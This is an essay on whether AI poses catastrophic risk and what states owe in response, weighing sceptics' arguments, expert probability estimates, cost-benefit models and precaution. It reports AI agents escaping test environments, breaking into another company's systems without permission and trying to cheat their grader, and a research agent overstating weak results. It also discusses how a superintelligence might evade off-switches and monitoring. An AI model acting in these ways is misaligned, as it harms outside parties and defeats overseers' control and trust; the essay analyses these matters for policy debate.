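Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that global rules may become politically possible only after a crisis has made the danger of inaction obvious. Some past cases support this. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed to stop most nuclear tests that summer. The nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, and by September states had adopted a convention that requires them to warn one another about nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. Something similar seems to have happened on a smaller scale in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer, the United States and China had a warning channel by the end of September, though it lacks the convention's legal force.

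But a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement. States signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, after scientists had discovered the hole in the ozone layer but before it had caused a wave of cancers. COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet the World Health Organization's members didn't adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and the United States stayed out. An AI disaster could make agreement harder. If Americans believed that a Chinese model had shut down their hospitals, they might demand faster AI development instead of a treaty.

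Waiting for a crisis is also risky, because an incident large enough to frighten governments may be too large to recover from, and the people it would harm have not agreed to take that risk. So even governments that expect to act only after a disaster have a reason to prepare now. States could write the Chernobyl convention in five months partly because the IAEA already existed and had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before. The United States and China could start by agreeing on which AI incidents each must report and how soon, which would not require either country to slow its AI development.

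## The objection that the danger is overstated

Critics who say that people overstate the danger from AI may mean that very capable AI is still decades away, that it will spread slowly once it arrives, that it will not turn against people, or that there will be time to correct mistakes. These claims are separate, and evidence against one need not count against the others. For example, an AI system that proves theorems better than any mathematician might still take decades to change how hospitals work, and might never act against its owners' wishes.

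People would lose control of AI on a catastrophic scale only if it became very capable, gained access to important systems, acted against people's wishes and went uncorrected until the damage was done. If any of these four steps is very unlikely, so is the catastrophe, and a sceptic about loss of control may need to cast doubt on only one. Misuse requires fewer steps. A terrorist who wants help with a virus needs a capable model, but the model doesn't have to act against his wishes or have access to important systems.

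### Whether very capable AI is far off

The results of 2026 have weakened the claim that very capable AI is far off more than any other part of the objection. AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in only once, after the agent lost track of some login details.

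AI has also begun to do AI research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks such as improving a small language model. But a computer can score these tasks, so an agent can keep trying until the score improves. Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know how agents would handle a research question without such a score.

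In one study, researchers gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to an AI model, and extra computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded its work as if it were a conference submission. The agent did all the engineering without help, but its two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the graders rejected both. It had tested its ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. When automated reviewers pointed out flaws, it added caveats instead of changing the research design. It also finished both projects with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

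The experiment's sample of two papers is small. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A second run with a different company's model failed in nearly all the same ways, which makes it less likely that the first model was a poor choice. But OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so the experiment is better evidence about AI in the summer of 2026 than about AI in the next few years.

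Some dangerous skills are among those AI is improving at fastest. An agent that tries to break into a computer soon learns whether it succeeded, as it does when it submits a proof to a checking program. Someone can therefore doubt that AI will soon run a research programme and still expect it to become a very good hacker.

### Whether it will spread slowly

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the fullest case for slow change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI normal in the way that electricity and the internet are, meaning that it may transform the world, but over decades and under people's control. They distinguish between new methods, the products companies build with them, and how people use those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but people and organisations take a long time to change how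 they work. Factories became little more productive with electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, until owners rearranged their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Organisations adopt AI even more slowly when mistakes can kill. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which a hospital would not know in time for the warning to be useful.

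This argument is about how people use AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor can say that it would hold however fast the methods improved. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that readers turned to their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed, because the view had never depended on any one model. By the same reasoning, the mathematical results of 2026 do not refute it. Since the quality of new models cannot test the view, they suggest watching how quickly people adopt AI for consequential work. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts much faster adoption than they do.

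Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, this would protect jobs more than it would protect computers. The pace of economic change depends on the average user, but a single early user could start a pandemic. They also assume that the risks come mainly from using AI rather than from developing it, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Slow adoption can also hurt defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help organisations find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them, but a hospital that takes years to adopt a new scheduling system may be just as slow to adopt a new defence.

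### Whether it will turn against people

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will escape human control. In their view, the important question is how much power a system has to change its surroundings, and people have always used tools to increase their own. They would therefore compare an advanced AI with people who use AI, not with people working alone. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

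In the best-known story of AI turning against people, a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources, because power helps it reach that goal, and leaves people with nothing to live on. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a machine important work, because a system has to behave well on minor tasks before people trust it with major ones. For example, if a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored the traffic laws, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned.

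A system might also behave well in tests and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard this as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside a model, use other AI systems to watch it, limit what it has access to, and build in switches that stop it automatically. These measures should reduce the danger, but they depend on developers using them properly, and a company racing its competitors may be careless.

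They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI causes a disaster by acting against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that we could find out through research whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that, in early 2025, seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements showed that it would miss. Nuclear war is different, they say, because no measurement made today could establish whether it will happen. The distinction is useful, but it is no reason to ignore a speculative risk, because nobody knew that the asteroid would miss until the new measurements came in.

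In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation and restated their position. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. But they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they plan regular tests of whether AI can automate AI research, for early warning if it can. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had expected this automation to increase gradually rather than in a sudden leap. Sceptics in 2023 cited self-driving cars as a milestone that AI kept missing, but the 2026 essay uses them as an example of a technology that people resist even though it is safer than human drivers.

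Kapoor and colleagues want a broad range of defences and think the most neglected is resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. This position is compatible with the first premise of the argument for a shared duty, that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. It challenges the belief that slowing down AI is the only way to stay safe.

### Whether AI could improve itself explosively

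People will have less time to correct mistakes if AI can rapidly improve itself. In an intelligence explosion, each AI designs a better successor, at an increasing pace, until machines are far more intelligent than people. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants that AI may approach human intelligence but thinks the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion are much too strong. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, AI first doubles its intelligence in seven and a half months, but within a year and a half it is a thousand times as intelligent and its intelligence is growing toward infinity. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 model which implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth was accelerating when that model appeared, but it later slowed.

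Thorstad first argues that growth this fast would be so unusual that anyone who predicts it needs very strong evidence. He then argues that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s the figure had fallen below one. AI researchers would run out of easy discoveries too, however clever they were.

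A hypothetical example shows how much it matters whether the improvements shrink. If each successor is 10% better than the AI before it, the hundredth is almost 14,000 times as good as the original. But if each improvement is nine-tenths the size of the last (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), no successor is more than about 2.7 times as good as the original.

One slow step can also hold up the rest. If AI instantly did nine-tenths of the work of improving itself, and the other tenth took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Some slow steps are physical, such as mining materials, building chip factories and supplying electricity. Finally, Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing power has tended to produce only steady gains in performance, for example at chess and weather prediction. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022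 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

The philosopher David Chalmers defends the possibility of an intelligence explosion by assuming that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one example from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, is no evidence that growth would last. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than him but unable to design a computer.

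Bostrom argues that an AI's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. He gives several reasons to think that improvement could be easy for a while, such as that developers could train a system on much more text. Thorstad finds some of these gains plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce a machine vastly more intelligent than people.

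He makes a strong case against the most extreme forecasts. But a catastrophe does not require infinite intelligence, or even a thousandfold increase. *Rebooting the singularity* separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one and finds the weak version much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* also considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that AI could quickly improve itself enough to affect safety. In the example above, even the AI whose progress levels off becomes more than twice as good. A tenfold speed-up would also compress ten years of research into one, which might be too fast for legislators to keep up.

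Thorstad has complained that people retreat to weaker versions of the hypothesis when someone challenges it, according to the Into AI Safety podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. Retreating is legitimate if the weaker claim still supports the conclusion, and here it does, because the first premise requires only a serious risk of catastrophe. But anyone who retreats must also give up arguments that assume a machine with almost unlimited powers.

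Thorstad argues that Chalmers's example is a short stretch of growth that may not last, and he could say the same of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. This is a fair objection to predicting an intelligence explosion, but a few more years of the same growth could still leave governments with little time to react.

### Human frailty

Other critics say the real problem is people. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this argument from interviews, articles and blog posts. Slightly shortened, the argument has four premises.

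1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only with the help of human failings, such as greed, carelessness or poor judgement.
2. If so, reducing those failings reduces the threat.
3. We have other good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. If all this is true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

Therefore there is little need to spend much on such scenarios.

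Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise because separate groups of researchers might each act sensibly, yet their work could be dangerous once someone combines it. A defender can say that combining it without enough thought is a human failing. But if every technological disaster counts as a human failing, the premise becomes trivial and no longer helps anyone decide what to do. They also think people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough, and that with superintelligence there may be only one chance to get things right.

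Their best reply is to the fourth premise. To know which failings matter most, researchers may have to study how a takeover could happen. For example, a company that never considers whether a model might leave its test environment will not know that careless network settings are a serious failing. People can also work on both problems at once. Swoboda and colleagues say that a critic who thinks this would cost too much has to show it. But government budgets are limited, so those who defend work on takeover scenarios should also have to explain why it deserves a share.

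The reply succeeds against the critics' conclusion, because they have not shown that research on takeover scenarios is unnecessary. But it leaves much of their argument unrefuted, and Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing ordinary human failings would reduce many serious risks. This gives no support to the view that governments can do nothing, since states already regulate greedy and careless companies.

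### Checkpoints

The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the fear of an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one". Others have added that people would have further chances to stop it. A superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until they had automated the whole economy, so until then it would have a reason to keep them alive. It also could not use weapons of mass destruction unless it got access to them. Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, thought in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to destroy them and switch it off. By 2023 he was warning that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

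As Swoboda and colleagues state the argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed several checkpoints. People could intervene at each one, so they can prevent the disaster.

They reply that a superintelligence could get past the later checkpoints. It could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. This shows only that the later checkpoints could fail. Their definition of superintelligence includes being much better than people at planning and persuasion, so much of the conclusion is already in the definition. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask how the system got its power. Still, the argument about checkpoints gives no good reason to think an off switch will work, and anyone who relies on one needs such a reason.

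Swoboda and colleagues consider the first checkpoint, the decision whether to build a superintelligence, more promising. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and cooperate to stop everyone from building it. New models sometimes have abilities that their developers did not predict, and commercial competition gives companies a reason to play down the danger. As evidence that cooperation is unlikely, Swoboda and colleagues note that no AI laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 open letter called for.

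That evidence is now partly out of date. OpenAI twice halted some of its training in 2026, and Anthropic postponed a training run without waiting for an accident. But these were short delays by individual companies, so they don't show that rivals could agree to stop together. The reply shows that checkpoints do not guarantee safety, but it does not show that they are useless when someone is ready to use them. This helps defenders of a shared duty, whose third premise is that states acting together can reduce the risk.

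### What the incidents of 2026 show

Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments in 2026. The most serious case, the break-in at Hugging Face, did little damage, but people draw opposite conclusions from it.

Amodei saw the break-in as a warning that more capable agents with the same faulty aims could cause a catastrophe. A sceptic can describe the same events as ordinary security failures. The test environments had weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by pausing training and tightening its security. On this view, the incidents show that people learn from small mistakes before they make large ones, as they did with cars and aircraft.

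Each side is partly right. The incidents weaken the claim that AI will not act against people's wishes, because agents have done so in practice. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor discussed a game-playing agent that drove a boat in endless circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. They expected agents that chase a badly chosen score to be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. OpenAI's agents tried to cheat their grader but were also able to break into another company. They did this without permission, so the fact that nobody had yet trusted them with important work offered little protection.

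The incidents are not evidence that AI models hate people or want to rule them. They also don't show that a model can resist being shut down by its developer, since OpenAI was able to stop using its most advanced models. So the claim that there will be time to correct mistakes still stands, but it is weaker, because another model got out in September after OpenAI had paused and tightened its security following the first break-in. Taking several attempts to fix a problem is acceptable when each failure does little damage, but not when one failure could shut down the world's hospitals.

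The incidents may change few experts' minds, because the two sides mostly agree about what AI can do now. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk in their sample, 106 were pessimistic and 87 were optimistic. They found that the guests differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect.

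Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, two AI researchers on the podcast, both regard extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether people can keep AI safe. LeCun expects people to invent countermeasures as AI advances, such as personal AI assistants that block manipulative messages as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligence forever is like building a perpetual motion machine, and that people would not get a second chance after a mistake. LeCun is right that people have developed countermeasures before, but only against dangers they survived long enough to counter. Yampolskiy asks for a guarantee of permanent safety, which no one has for any other technology either.

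### What experts and forecasters estimate

Many people learned only after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction, and that some put it at 10%, 20% or far higher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). One of the largest surveys, in 2023, reached 2,778 AI researchers. It asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers.

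More than two years later, the audience at a public event at Harvard answered a modified version of the same question, and their average answer before the event was about 50%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the original question. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), users of the forecasting website Metaculus estimated in March 2026 that humanity had a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of those five percentage points.

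| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% |
| Audience at a Harvard event | More than two years after the 2023 survey | A modified version of the researchers' question | Median in the 40–60% range, mean 50.5% |
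| 241 language models | 2026 | The researchers' question | Median 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8% |

Individual experts differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 99.9% from Yampolskiy, 46% from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, 20% from Yoshua Bengio and 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, while *The Economics of p(doom)* puts LeCun's below 0.01%. They were not all estimating the same thing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as giving a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". People might recover from such a catastrophe. Many of the other experts did not specify a date.

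The people who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe have no track record of predicting one. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI forecasters have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model, so their estimates are personal judgements. Forecasters with a good record on elections may not be good at predicting extinction. They also have little incentive to predict it accurately, because nobody would survive to penalise those who had called it unlikely.

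Wording can change the answers too. The 2023 survey used four versions of the question, and the median answer was 5% for three and 10% for the fourth. AI Impacts' *FAQ* treats the similar medians as a sign that the finding is robust. They are good evidence that researchers give similar answers to similar questions, though those answers could still be wrong. Asked what would follow if AI could outperform people at every task, 38% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction.

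Survey results also depend on who chooses to answer. People who attend an event about AI and extinction are probably more worried than most, which helps to explain the Harvard result. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to study it. The language models agree with one another far more than the human experts do, but they learned from human writing, including writing about this debate, so they can hardly count as 241 independent experts.

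Differences of opinion about each step can also compound into much larger differences in the total. A catastrophic loss of control requires all four steps. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, gets a total of 41%. At 50% for each step the total is about 6%, and at 10% it is 0.01%. The highest of these estimates for each step is eight times the lowest, but the resulting totals differ by a factor of about 4,000.

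The weakness of these estimates is no reason to believe the low ones, though sceptics sometimes treat it as one. LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% is also a personal judgement, with no better track record than Bengio's 20%. It requires great confidence that at least one of the four steps will fail, or fair confidence that each of them will. A sceptic may have separate reasons for a low figure, such as Thorstad's argument that explosive growth would be extraordinary. But that argument applies much less to an engineered pandemic or an attack on the world's computers, since neither requires an intelligence explosion.

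The weakness of the estimates is no reason to accept the high ones either. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9% leaves almost no chance that developers will find a way to control AI or that governments will stop them in time. A government relying on the surveys alone could not rule out a risk below 1% or above 20%.

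## How likely a catastrophe must be before states owe action

People often have duties before they know whether anyone is in danger, so a government may owe something even while expert estimates are this far apart. A passer-by who sees a shape in Singer's pond that is probably a log still ought to walk closer and look, though she needn't ruin her clothes until she has more reason to think it is a child. What a state owes may depend on the probability of a catastrophe in the same way.

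Governments could use at least three rules to decide whether to act. They could weigh expected costs against expected benefits, take precautions as soon as a threat is plausible, or choose measures that do well on every credible view of the danger.

### Weighing costs and benefits

A measure's expected benefit is the sum of its possible benefits, each multiplied by its probability. A measure that cuts the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves 8.2 million of the world's 8.2 billion people in expectation, although it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone and otherwise makes no difference.

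The same measure saves an expected 340,000 lives among the 340 million people in the United States. Officials compare such benefits with costs using the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the measure is worth about $4.4 trillion to Americans. A one-in-a-million reduction, which is a thousand times smaller, saves an expected 8,200 lives worldwide, including 340 in the United States, and is worth $4.4 billion to Americans. That is many times the cost of the EU's 36-person evaluation unit.

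These calculations depend on how much a measure reduces the risk, so a government can do them without knowing the total risk. But the reduction can't be larger than the total risk. If the chance of extinction is only 0.01%, no measure can cut it by 0.1 percentage points.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They count only catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people, so each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in one. They assume the programme would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their most cautious calculation has three steps.

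1. Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 of 330 million people in expectation.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. The benefit comes only after ten years, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

Under assumptions they consider more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the argument works even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

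The weak point is the estimate that the programme would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley don't base on any measurement. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and find it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI. On their cautious assumptions, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000.

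Justifying the pandemic measures takes less guesswork. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have occurred about once a century, and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. If AI makes it easier to engineer a virus, a government can use this calculation to justify some safeguards on models without taking any view about extinction.

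A government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens will still do too little. Americans, for example, are about 4% of the people whom a reduction in extinction risk would save. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone but well worth the cost for a group of countries that share it. Countries also need to be careful when they compare their benefits in dollars, because people in Kenya can afford to pay less for safety than Americans can, but that doesn't mean their lives matter less.

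### How much of its income a country should spend

The economist Charles Jones asks how much a country should spend to make AI safer if it cares only about its present population. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats the risk from AI in a similar way and derives the formula

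s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where s is the share of income that the country spends on reducing the risk. On the right, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of the average person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. At $10 million per life, V is about 180. If the risk is 1% and η is only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8% of its income.

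Jones then builds a fuller model in which each additional dollar reduces the risk by less. In his main example, people face a single 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's output would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which still leaves a risk of 0.67%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best spending level to 29.5% of output a year.

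He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of output, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. But in a third of them the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. Solving his equation for different risks, with his other main assumptions unchanged, shows that spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24%. The dispute over probability therefore matters for budgets this large.

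The likelihood of catastrophe matters less for cheap measures. In Jones's model, the first dollar spent is only slightly more effective than the next, but a real government can fund the most cost-effective measures first. The model also assumes that AI will be developed in any case, so it can help in setting a research budget but can't settle whether to halt development.

Jones's model also shows how uncertain the effect of spending is. On his main assumptions, spending $400 billion over ten years would lower America's risk from AI by only about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to reduce risk by at least 20 times as much, though their programme would also cover pandemics and nuclear war.

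### Tiny chances of vast losses

A common objection is that this reasoning would justify anything. Philosophers call an extreme version Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magic to kill a trillion trillion people. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if the threatened loss is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability seems to show that you should hand over your wallet.

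The calculations above mostly avoid this problem because they count only people alive today. The most the United States can lose, at $13 million for each of its 340 million people, is about $4,400 trillion. Avoiding a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing it all is therefore worth only about $4,400.

The problem returns if governments also count everyone who might ever live. Andrew Leigh, an Australian politician and economist, cites an estimate in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that there could be a billion billion future people for every person who has lived so far. On that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would save far more people in expectation than have ever existed. Shulman and Thornley say that this kind of argument "overshoots", because a government that followed it would demand extreme sacrifices from its citizens for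 minuscule reductions in risk, and voters would not accept this. Even someone who believes that future people matter a great deal can agree that a democratic government should not base its budget on this calculation.

The objection that nobody knows how much any measure reduces the risk is harder to answer. A government can at least calculate how effective a measure would have to be to justify its cost. If states divided the hypothetical $100 billion safety budget in proportion to their computing power, the United States would pay $75 billion a year. Each year's payment would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 0.0017 percentage points. Officials may not know the true effect, but they can judge whether an effect that small is believable. This method doesn't help with measures that might increase the risk, such as a one-sided pause.

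### The cost of delay

Slowing AI may also cost lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently advanced AI might find cures for much of what kills them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Suppose that people have 40 more years to live on average without it, and 1,400 years if it succeeds and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everybody at once, launching it immediately raises average life expectancy whenever

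(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching, but most people who want a slowdown are asking for a delay. Bostrom also works out how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the danger. Launching at once is usually best when the initial risk is low, but at higher risks it is best to wait, typically for less than ten years. The wait is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because fast progress soon makes the launch safe and very slow progress makes waiting pointless.

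Bostrom's results depend on the medical advances he hopes for, and he considers only the interests of people already alive. In a comment on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the online forum LessWrong, he says he would not endorse this view all things considered. It is also doubtful that a few developers have the right to take this risk on behalf of eight billion people, many of whom would refuse it.

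Still, delay could also lose lives. Each day 170,000 people die, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points to save more lives than it lost. If superintelligence would prevent only one death in ten, the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.08 points. So anyone who thinks the total risk is 0.01% can't defend even a one-year delay as a way to prevent extinction, while someone who thinks it is 10% may be able to.

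### Precaution once a threat is plausible

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. He was responding to commentators, including the editors of *Nature*, who had dismissed the existential risk from AI.

Price's main argument is that wrongly ignoring a threat to everyone would be far worse than wrongly investigating one, so those who want to set the threat aside have the heavier burden of proof. Emergency rooms similarly admit many people with harmless chest pain to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack. Criminal courts do the reverse and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price asks whether those who would set the AI threat aside have honestly estimated the chance that they are mistaken. If a government gives 90% weight to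 LeCun's estimate of 0.01% and 10% to the researchers' median of 5%, it gets a risk of about 0.5%, fifty times LeCun's figure.

Price also recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the seals in its rockets fail, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one disaster in 100,000 launches, while NASA's engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. For AI that threatens the whole species, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper bound on acceptable risk.

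If governments applied that number to every decision, they would have to stop many things besides AI, since the risk of nuclear war alone is far above one in 10 million. But Price's principle is about which dangers deserve attention, and a government can investigate a danger without banning whatever might cause it. He accepts that Pascal's mugging is a fair objection to caring about tiny probabilities, but replies that leading AI scientists give much higher ones and that governments should rely on expertise to judge which warnings are credible.

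In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of precaution, considers cases in which people know what could happen but can't say how likely it is. One response is the maximin rule, under which a government picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the rule's appeal with a choice between two gambles. In one you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the other you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the odds, the second seems wiser.

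Gardiner borrows three conditions for using the rule from the philosopher John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they would give up to avoid it. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein objects that the third condition rarely holds in practice. He argues that eliminating every worst case from AI would also eliminate enormous gains in health, safety and income, and perhaps what he calls "miracles". He imagines a society that spends everything it has on preventing catastrophes of unknown probability and has nothing left to address serious harms that are 90% certain.

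Yet Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes, including those AI might cause. When the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be unwise, he considers strong protective measures reasonable, even if some turn out to be unnecessary. Druzin and colleagues point out that opponents of AI regulation cite his earlier book *Laws of Fear* but overlook the Anti-Catastrophe Principle he defends there. He recommends a large margin of safety against such dangers and asks governments to choose the cheapest way of achieving it. This is a weaker test than a full cost-benefit analysis because it assumes the margin is worth achieving.

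Gardiner's conditions work best as a test of particular measures. A government that requires companies to report break-ins by their models gives up almost none of AI's benefits, so precaution supports the requirement even if nobody can estimate the risk. A long halt might give up a great deal, and it has bad worst cases too, such as a pandemic that better AI would have stopped. A government considering a measure that would sacrifice large benefits therefore has to consider how likely the disaster is.

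### The case against regulating now

In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the law professor John McGinnis argues that governments should not regulate AI for existential risk, at least for now. He gives four reasons. The danger is neither imminent nor probable. Regulators can't tell which lines of research are dangerous, so they would hold up useful work. Rules in one country could strengthen hostile states that ignore them. And an international ban wouldn't work, because nobody could verify that another country was obeying it. He proposes that governments subsidise safe kinds of AI instead, which would also teach them more about the dangers. He had argued in *Accelerating AI* (2010) that holding AI back would empower the worst nations on earth.

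It was easier to call the danger remote in 2022 than after AI agents broke into another company's systems in 2026. His points about verification and hostile states remain serious, but they apply mainly to bans. A rule that developers must report dangerous incidents avoids these objections because it helps the country that adopts it even if no other country does.

McGinnis's point about ignorance supports some regulation. If officials can't tell which research is dangerous, they need access to laboratories and staff who can test models. And if they should wait until they know more, someone has to watch for evidence that would justify acting. An article in Lawfare adds that regulators in other fields have long had to act without exact probabilities. McGinnis, a leading opponent of regulation, also accepts that the state should pay for safer AI, which is one of the duties that defenders of shared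 responsibility propose.

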